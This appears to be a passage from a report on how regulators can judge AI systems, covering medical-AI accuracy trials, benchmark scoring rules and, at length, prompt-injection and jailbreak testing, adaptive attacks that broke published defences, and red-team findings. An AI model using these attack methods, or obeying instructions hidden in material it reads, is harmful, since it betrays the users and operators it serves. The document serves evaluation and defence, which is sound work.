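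In the planned analysis, which adjusted specificity for the change in recruitment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

### Which goals the trial met

The trial had two sets of numbers that could be called its goals. For the formal test, IDx had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with a 2.5% chance of error on each. The lower confidence bounds were 81.8% and 88.3%, so the trial succeeded under its own rule.

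The paper's headline comparison uses higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. In the trial's statistical plan, these were the performance levels the trial was large enough to detect reliably. The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls them performance thresholds. Both the point estimate and the lower bound for specificity exceeded its threshold. For sensitivity, only the point estimate exceeded 85%, and the lower bound was more than three percentage points below it.

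A simple binomial calculation, which leaves out the trial's statistical adjustments, shows how much the choice of rule matters for the 198 patients with the disease:

| Rule for sensitivity | Detections needed | Verdict on 173 detections |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound above 75% | 161 | Pass |
| Observed rate above 85% | 169 | Pass |
| Lower bound above 85% | 179 | Fail |

The last rule would have been very demanding. With 198 patients, about nine in ten systems with a true sensitivity of 87% would fail it. The trial used one level that should fail and a higher one that should pass, much as Truett recommends to military testers. But someone who reads that IDx-DR "exceeded" 85% could easily conclude that its true sensitivity is above 85%, when the trial only supports the claim that it is above about 82%.

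These figures also leave out 73 people who finished the trial without a complete result. The expert grading was missing for 40 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That is still high enough to rule out 75%, but it is below 85%.

The other 33 got no diagnosis because the software rejected their photographs, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would reduce sensitivity to about 83%, but this would be fair only if clinics ignored the instructions to retest or refer anyone without a result.

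### What the FDA weighed besides the goals

The system missed 25 of the 198 patients, or about one in eight. The FDA still judged the risk from missed cases to be low, partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat screening gives clinics another chance to find it. Every missed case lowers sensitivity by the same amount, but the severity of the missed cases mattered too. IDx-DR caught everyone in the more advanced stages of retinopathy, including all 16 people with the most severe form, although it missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

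False alarms worried the FDA less, because they lead to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. In the trial, 72.7% of alarms were correct. That figure was high partly because the trial deliberately recruited high-risk patients. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, it would be about 48%.

The authorization also came with conditions. It covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and clinics must use one particular camera. IDx had to provide training and state in advance which software changes would require a new submission.

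For later software of the same kind, the FDA requires developers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, but its rule sets no minimums, so developers can have different goals for the same disease. According to Innolitics, AEYE-DS, a 2022 competitor, had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. If the FDA had applied those goals to the lower confidence bounds from the IDx-DR trial, IDx-DR would have missed the sensitivity goal by 0.2 percentage points.

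### Accuracy evidence for medical AI in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since drafted more general guidance on what developers should submit. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) asks developers to explain how they chose any decision cutoff and whether the version they tested differs from the one they will sell. The agency wants to know that nobody adjusted the model without the FDA's agreement after seeing the test data. If a doctor will interpret the output, the developer may also need to show how well doctors perform with and without the system.

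Under the draft, the required tests depend on the risk of each device. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that the draft's suggested measures include predictive values and the full counts from the confusion matrix. A hospital can use these to work out how many false alarms to expect among its own patients.

The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding requirements. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finalizing it a top priority for its 2027 fiscal year. Meanwhile, the FDA continues to write binding rules for one type of device at a time. It published two of these rules on 30 November 2026. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), one covers software for analysing images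 from swallowed capsule cameras. The FDA had first applied the classification in that rule almost three years earlier.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this approach, because a chatbot that discusses symptoms has no fixed list of outputs to put in a confusion matrix. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices. One of its ideas, according to the law firm Katten, is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A system would first take benchmark tests, and then the developer would confirm its performance in clinical use. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance and poses 26 questions.

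### How the scoring rule decides which language models pass

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so testers have to decide how many attempts to count. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

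The usual score is the share of single attempts that are correct. A stricter consistency score estimates how often four attempts at the same question would all be correct. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six attempts, its single-attempt score is 83%. Only five of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no wrong answer, so its consistency score is 33%. Kelly and colleagues calculate the strictest score by multiplying the consistency scores of the four questions in a family, which estimates how often a model would get all 16 attempts right.

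The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on the strictest score. If an agency set a pass threshold of 90%, the number of models that passed would depend almost entirely on the scoring rule:

| What a model must get right | Models scoring at least 90%, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| At least one of 16 attempts across a family | 18 |
| At least one of four attempts at a question | 14 |
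| A single attempt | 12 |
| All four attempts at a question | 9 |
| All 16 attempts across a family | 1 |

Only OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed under the strictest rule, scoring 92.4%. Its margin of error was 4.3 percentage points, so no model would have passed if the agency had required the lower confidence bound to reach 90%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, it would have got all 16 attempts at a question right about 70% of the time. It did better because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. Such mistakes are easier to manage, since testers can find them and warn users about them.

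The right rule depends on how people will use the system. The single-attempt score matters to a claimant who asks the benefits assistant one question. The stricter scores matter more if the agency needs to treat claimants alike, because two people in the same position may word their questions differently. They also matter when a system must complete many steps in a row without a mistake.

I wouldn't treat the 86% figure as an estimate of reliability in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used to build the test had got it wrong. This makes the test harder than a random selection of easy questions. People who tried the original questions with only pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time.

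The verdict also applies only to the settings the testers used. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% to 63.1% on the strictest score when it had less time to reason. An agency that tests a model at its highest setting and then runs it at a lower one has tested a different configuration from the one it uses.

### What accuracy leaves out about guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say so. An accuracy score treats a wrong guess and "I don't know" alike, since neither is correct. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, points out that this rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right. Its 6,000-question factual test, AA-Omniscience, therefore also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

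In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the improvement.

Choosing one of these rates over the other can reverse a decision. Suppose one assistant answers 62% of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 92% of the rest, while another answers 58% correctly and gives wrong answers to 51% of the rest. The first gives about 350 wrong answers and the second about 214. If the agency requires 60% accuracy, only the first assistant passes. If it instead limits wrong answers to 25% of questions, only the second does.

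A model can get a low guessing rate by declining to answer nearly everything, so a low rate isn't enough by itself. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from around the same time, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and declining scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it is better than declining only when p is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, the model should always guess. If the agency considers a wrong answer about housing benefit four times as bad as a right answer is good, k is 4, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

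### When the answer key is wrong

Accuracy scores also depend on the answers that testers treat as correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly might match only 83 of the official answers, so it would score 84% and fail a 90% threshold because of errors in the answer key.

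Experts can also disagree about which grading criteria to use. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic eye disease, describes a Dutch study that compared IDx-DR with the judgement of three retinal specialists. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% when the specialists used one set of criteria and 68% when they used another. The first result would meet an 85% goal and the second would fall well short, so a sensitivity goal means little unless it specifies the grading criteria.

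Checking the answers before the test can remove many of these problems, though it takes a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 question families during their final audit because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults.

### Leaked test questions

If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers. Suppose the benefits assistant would get 85% of new questions right, but its training data included 200 of the 500 test questions and it remembers all 200 answers. It would score 91% and pass a 90% threshold that it should have failed. Outsiders usually can't check for this directly, because developers rarely publish their training data.

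In about 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. A model that gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle would have answered the original correctly. This doesn't prove that the riddle was in its training data, but it shows why a correct answer to a famous question is weak evidence of reasoning.

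The most common remedy is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back the other 432. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. But with this many questions and a score of around 90%, chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points, so a modest leak might go unnoticed.

A test also becomes less secret as developers reuse it. The FDA cleared a new version of IDx-DR in 2022. According to Innolitics's summary, the evidence came from running the new version on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, almost the same as before. The comparison is useful because both versions were tested on data from the same patients, but the second test was less independent than the first because the developer had known the original trial's results for years.

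### Unrepresentative samples

An earlier laboratory study found a sensitivity of 97% for a nearly identical version of IDx-DR. In the clinics, sensitivity was 87%, so the system missed about 13% of cases instead of 3%. If the goal had been 90%, the system would have passed the laboratory test but failed the trial.

Abràmoff and colleagues offer several explanations for the ten-point drop. Newly trained clinic staff took worse photographs than professionals, and the trial enrolled patients as they came instead of selecting images afterwards. The experts in the trial also had better images than the software did, so they could see disease that it had little chance of detecting. In the laboratory, both had used the same photographs. Some of the drop therefore came from a more demanding reference standard, but the trial can't show how much.

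One remedy is to test the system where people will use it, with the staff who will operate it. A cheaper one is to use test data from places that supplied no training data. The FDA's draft guidance recommends this, according to Mondaq. Such a test would expose, for example, a model that has learned to recognize a particular hospital's scanner. For the benefits assistant, the agency could draw its test questions at random from those claimants asked on the phone line, including the confused and badly spelled ones.

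### Failures in subgroups

A good average can hide poor results for some of the people or tasks it covers. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen got 93% on the strictest score for mathematical and rule-following questions in Humanity's First Exam, but only 48% for questions about images. Its overall score was 69%.

The IDx-DR trial found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by race. But these measures exclude participants without complete results, who made up 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) and 34 of 557 white participants (6%), according to the trial's table of participants. The paper reports that participants with and without complete results did not differ significantly by race, yet a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The table doesn't show how many of the incomplete results were due to the software and how many to missing expert grades.

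The FDA draft recommends analysing subgroups and warns that poor performance in one subgroup could make a device unsafe for that group. Public files often lack the information needed to check subgroup performance. Xtalks cites a review in which only 3.6% of AI device approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the data.

Results for small subgroups are also hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra, the only model above 90% on the strictest score, got 88.9% in the reasoning and language category. That category has only 18 question families, and the confidence interval runs from 72% to 100%, so the result doesn't establish that the model falls short of 90% there. The IDx-DR trial had 12 Asian participants with complete results, too few to show much about how well the system works for Asian patients.

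An agency that wants to measure an accuracy of around 90% to within five percentage points needs about 140 independent cases in each subgroup, so it has to choose the subgroups before it collects the data. If the system does badly on one subgroup, the agency can authorize a narrower use. For example, it might let the benefits assistant answer typed questions but keep uploads of photographed letters switched off.

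## Adversarial robustness tests: measuring resistance to defined attacks

An accuracy test uses the inputs that people happen to send, but an attacker looks for the input most likely to make the system fail. The result of an adversarial robustness test depends heavily on who attacks and for how long, so the same system can easily meet a threshold against one attacker and fall far short of it against another.

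### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of cases that a system still gets right under the worst allowed change to the input. Suppose the benefits assistant handles 92 of 100 uploaded letters correctly, an ordinary accuracy of 92%. Testers then add three known hidden instructions to every letter, one at a time. Each instruction makes the assistant mishandle ten letters it had previously got right, so accuracy falls to 82%. But if each instruction causes errors in a different ten letters, an attacker who picks the best one for each letter will succeed with 30, and robust accuracy is 62%.

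The same test also produces two attack success rates. Of the 276 attempts on letters the assistant could handle, 30 (11%) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded on 30 of those 92 letters (33%). An agency that required a rate below 20% would have to specify which rate it meant.

A fourth instruction that nobody tried might spoil still more letters. Testing therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

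### What determines the result

Testers have to decide what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts to allow, and what counts as a success.

An attacker's access ranges from full knowledge of a model's inner workings to seeing only its answers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked a defence called MELON, which runs a model twice and compares its actions. Their attacks succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

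The changes that testers let an attacker make depend on how people could reach the system. For an image classifier, testers might let the attacker alter each pixel slightly. For the benefits assistant, they would probably let the attacker write anything in an uploaded letter but not change the agency's own instructions. An instruction hidden in material that a system reads is called a prompt injection.

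An attack success rate can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot. Against one combination of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some fragment of the chatbot's instructions, but the worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret was worth 0.30. The attack success rate was therefore 0.5% if any fragment counted and zero if only the secrets did.

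Evaluators often use another AI model to classify attacks as successful or failed, and its errors affect the measured success rate. Suppose 2% of attacks actually succeed, and the model correctly labels 90% of those but also labels 4% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured rate will be 5.7%, so the system will fail a "below 5%" threshold that it actually meets. Nasr and colleagues found such models unreliable enough that they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

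In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless because these choices differ. They liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. More test cases wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

### Repeated attacks

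If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A threshold for attack success rate is incomplete unless it includes the number of attempts. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Suppose the benefits agency requires a success rate below 5%. The assistant passes if the attacker gets one attempt (2%) or two (4%), but fails with three (5.9%). To stay below 5% over 50 attempts, it would have to stop all but about one attempt in 1,000, and testers would need about 2,900 attempts without a success to show this at 95% confidence.

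The right number depends on how the system is exposed. The agency might lock an account after three suspicious uploads, but an attacker can spread attempts across many targets. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1 that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant reading those inboxes had a 2% chance of obeying the email, about 20 would obey it.

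Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard, so many extra attempts go into situations where they have little chance.

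The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk from plain repetition, but it can understate the risk when the attacker learns from failure. Deep and colleagues used an AI attacker that made ten attempts per round and refined the most promising ones. Two of the defences held for more than 240 rounds with only minor leaks, then failed almost completely in a single round. Testers who stopped after 25 rounds would have seen little sign of this.

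Anthropic now reports both the share of attack attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. In its July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, and at least once in 13 of the scenarios (32.5%). The model would therefore meet a 5% threshold for attempts but miss the same threshold for scenarios.

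### The US government's agent-hijacking tests

Many robustness tests use a fixed attack suite, a list of prewritten attacks that testers run on every system. Other tests let the attacker adapt to the system and its defences. In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a direct comparison of the two.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The agent carried out office tasks in AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich, while reading material that contained malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. If an agency had set a maximum attack success rate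 of 15%, the agent would have passed with the old attacks and failed with the new ones.

The testers developed their attacks on some of the tasks and measured success on others, so they hadn't just tailored the attacks to the test questions. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments they weren't designed for. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing exactly how the target is set up.

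CAISI also repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI notes that the average is a poor measure of the risk, because a low success rate for data theft may matter more than a high one for harmless emails.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a much broader test of adapted attacks, covering 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work. These methods included automated search, training an attacking model by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

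The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed suite to 96%. For two defences that rely on careful prompting, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for malicious text, did better than most, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

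On a smaller set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. Even an adapted automated attack may therefore miss many vulnerabilities.

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though less pronounced. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), attacks in a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues got past each of the eight defences tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The paper measured these rates on 40 cases selected for their vulnerability, so it may overstate the gap between the fixed and adapted rates.

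Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not what resources that would take. That is the right question when someone claims that a defence is secure, but an official deciding whether to let an assistant read letters also needs to know the resources required. A defence that takes experts a month to break might be good enough for a service where each successful attack gains very little, and a 95% attack success rate alone doesn't show how difficult the attacks were.

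### Stronger attackers in 2026

Developers have since made their models much harder to hijack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this had solved the problem. They had 16 AI agents attack a model together, sharing notes and building on each other's best attempts. They tested each model in 100 scenarios, and an attack succeeded if it made the model take one specific action unrelated to the user's request.

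Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model they tested. Its results against a threshold of "fewer than 5% of scenarios broken" would have been as follows:

| Model running the attack | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, out of 100 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash | 150 | 0 | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13 | Fail |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 | 34 | Fail |

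The model had no failures in 100 scenarios against each of the weaker attackers, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3% on its failure rate. It would therefore have passed against any one of them even if the agency had compared that bound with the threshold. The bound accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not for a better attacker. The attackers improve whenever a better model comes out, so an official may want to repeat the test then, even if the system hasn't changed.

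Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models with their external defences switched off and counted harmless actions as well as harmful ones, so the 34% figure isn't an estimate of how often attackers could do damage through a finished product. They included harmless actions because a model may refuse a harmful request only when it recognizes the harm, and could still obey an attacker whose requests look innocent individually.

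The attacker in an "adaptive" test can still be weak. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a publicly available adaptive attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash, this time with its external defences on, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios (2.5%). Their own attacker broke 6 of the 80 (7.5%), with at most 25 attempts at each. If the pass threshold were 5%, the model would pass when tested with the public attack but fail when tested with theirs.

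Anthropic's September tests show an even larger change. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of its automated attacker and ran both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection switched off:

| System | Older attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
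| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker but considerably less safe under the stronger one, so an agency's choice between them would have depended on which attacker it used.

Anthropic considers the stronger test a stress test, not a forecast, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the target that well, and repeated attempts may lead to their detection. These are fair points, although CAISI's attacks also worked on tasks that hadn't been used to develop them.

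The table's results also come from more than three models. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged a request as a possible cyberattack, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all of the stronger attacker's successes came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 might still have failed on the diverted requests, because they may have included the most effective attacks. Testers therefore also need to cover whatever handles the requests that a safeguard diverts.

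### Defences that held

The defences that did best in 2026 mostly work outside the model. Progent, for instance, checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions. The benefits assistant might have permission to open a case only for the claimant who is logged in. A hidden instruction could still cause the model to try to open a case for someone else, but Progent would block that action.

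Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent with a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of a fixed attack suite from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the adapted attack was probably weak, because it did worse than the fixed attacks, which a capable attacker could have used instead. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and leave stronger attacks to future work.

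Deep and colleagues report that a filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks by blocking any reply that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. Each of the individual defences that relied on the model eventually failed. However, the filter and the scoring rule searched for much the same text, so a secret that left the system in an altered form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

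No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on in Anthropic's browser tests, which covered 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios that such attacks could break would be 2.7%. But the attackers developed their attacks against an older model and had no chance to adapt them to these safeguards. The result supports the claim that Fable 5.1 resists attacks developed against other systems, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker who had studied it with these safeguards in place.

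### Mathematical guarantees

A proof of robustness, usually called a certificate, covers every change within a defined set, including changes nobody has thought of. It gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper limit. If a proof showed that the assistant would handle 40 of the benefits agency's 100 letters correctly under any change in the set, and it still handled 62 correctly under known attacks, its robust accuracy on those letters would be between 40% and 62%. If the agency required 50%, it would not yet know whether the assistant had passed.

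One common method for image classifiers, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and lets the classifications vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, no small change to the original image can overturn it. For noise with standard deviation σ and a winning share of at least p, the guarantee covers any change up to a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

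With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker would reach that distance by changing every value by 0.003. This change is smaller than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and too small to see. A small sticker on the photographed object would change the image by far more than the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

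Guarantees are still very limited for the language models behind assistants and agents. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both text and images, finds that certificates suit individual components, such as the part that processes images. Certifying the whole path from input to written answer remains difficult, and current methods largely cannot certify that a model will resist malicious instructions.

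Generated text is harder to certify than a classification because changing one word affects the probabilities of all the words after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with attacks on training data, adds that a different word isn't necessarily worse. Requiring proof that the assistant's wording never changes would be too strict, but proving that its meaning stays acceptable requires a precise definition of "acceptable".

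*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certified language models for certain tasks, to a limited extent and with conservative guarantees. It deals with changes that were not chosen to cause harm. Such a certificate could help show that the benefits assistant copes with untidy inputs, but it would provide no assurance against an attacker.

Guaranteeing limits on what the surrounding system can do, even if the model inside it is fooled, is more promising. CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses one model to plan the work and a separate one to read untrusted material. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, an injected instruction can't reach the planning model and can only change information that the reading model extracts. Ordinary program code checks where each piece of information came from before allowing an action.

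If the benefits assistant were a CaMeL-style system, a malicious letter could not make it open a case that the plan didn't include. The letter might still give a false date for the end of someone's job, which the assistant would record. The guarantee also depends on the agency writing the right permissions and labelling its sources correctly.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, with no successful attacks of the kind it was designed to stop. CaMeL's developers showed that information could still leak indirectly. An official could reasonably accept such a guarantee for the actions it covers and still ask for tests of everything else, including the loss of seven percentage points in completed tasks.

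### What fixed suites are still good for

Fixed suites are useful for ruling systems out, even though a pass doesn't show that a system is secure, because adapted attacks can raise a success rate from 2% to 96%. If a system falls to attacks anyone can look up, an official can turn it down without having experts study it for a month.

Fixed suites are also good at catching regressions, changes that make a system worse. Gray Swan ran its older attacker without adapting it to each new model, so it worked much like a fixed suite. Its success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. The September tests were the first to include requests that the safeguards passed to Opus 4.8, which answered more than half of the requests sent to Opus 5. No requests to Sonnet 5 were passed on, and the rate for that model stayed at about 0.3%. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had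 apparently made hijacking easier, and reusing the old test revealed this. With a new attacker each time, it would have been hard to tell whether the system or the attack had changed.

A shared suite also lets agencies hold every supplier to the same minimum standard. On a benchmark built from 1,804 attacks that had worked in public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest competitor from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also found sharp differences between 13 models in an open-ended search for successful attacks, although participants broke every model at least once. More capable models weren't always harder to hijack, so a buyer couldn't have predicted the ranking from the models' general abilities.

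Such comparisons are fair only if the attacks weren't aimed at specific models in the comparison. Models that served as targets in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. Suites also become too easy over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an older one in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A threshold on such a suite can still catch a serious regression, but it no longer helps an official choose between two good systems.

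## Red-team exercises: what a finding or a clean result proves

A red team searches for failures, so an official can't read its results like a test score. One failure that the team can reproduce proves that the system can fail that way, but doesn't show how often it will. A clean result proves less, and its value depends mostly on how often the same team finds failures in systems that have them.

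### A search is not a sample

Suppose two people spend a week trying to misuse the benefits assistant. On the fourth day, they write a letter that makes it open a case in a neighbour's name, and the letter works again in nine of the next ten attempts. The agency now knows that this failure is possible and that the letter causes it about 90% of the time. It doesn't know how many claimants the failure will harm next year, because the testers wrote the letter to cause the failure instead of sampling it from the letters claimants send, and the exercise didn't measure how often anyone will use the attack.

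Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof". Their objections to attack success rates mostly don't apply to it unless someone turns the findings into a rate.

A random sample of attacks can have a much lower success rate than attacks chosen by experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the California nonprofit research group FAR.AI, tested models for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 attacks that combined known techniques at random, 63 (6.3%) were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5. When experts chose the combinations from the same techniques, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. These figures don't measure how often real attackers will succeed,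 which depends on who they are and what they know.

Reproducing a failure matters because the first sighting may be a mistake. Kaur gives a reproduced finding a weight of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report the failure in a system incapable of it. If that chance is one in 50, a reproduced finding multiplies by 50 the odds that the assistant can open a case in the wrong name. A clean result barely changes those odds when the failure is very rare, because the testers would probably have missed it even if the assistant were capable of it.

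### Turning findings into a threshold

A list of findings has no pass mark, so an agency that wants one has to decide what to count. It could sort findings by severity. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how Scale, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers and governments, does this for hacking requests. Graders score what the user asked for before they read the answer, because a harmless answer can make a dangerous request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Together, the two scores determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. For example, if a model supplies a working scanner for security weaknesses, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check their own code, but critical when the user named a target.

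Severity classes let an agency set a different limit for each, such as no critical findings and at most three high ones. They also give a developer a reason to argue that a critical finding should be rated high. Oathout and colleagues recommend writing the scoring rules before testing starts, which makes that argument harder to win.

A stricter option is to allow no open critical findings. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is roughly a rule of this kind, since a model meets it only if no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set of techniques can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks of this kind, while FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues point out that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, because the standard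 leaves out many attacks, including all that adapt to the target.

A ban on open findings rewards developers for searching less, since a red team that stops after an afternoon will probably leave nothing open. The agency therefore also has to set a minimum amount of searching. Someone has to decide when a finding is closed, too. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a mitigation and tests again. According to Penligent, a security company that summarized OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but the institute expected more red teaming to find similar ones. Every reported finding can be closed while the underlying weakness remains, so it would make sense for the red team to try variations on a repaired attack before anyone marks the finding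 as closed.

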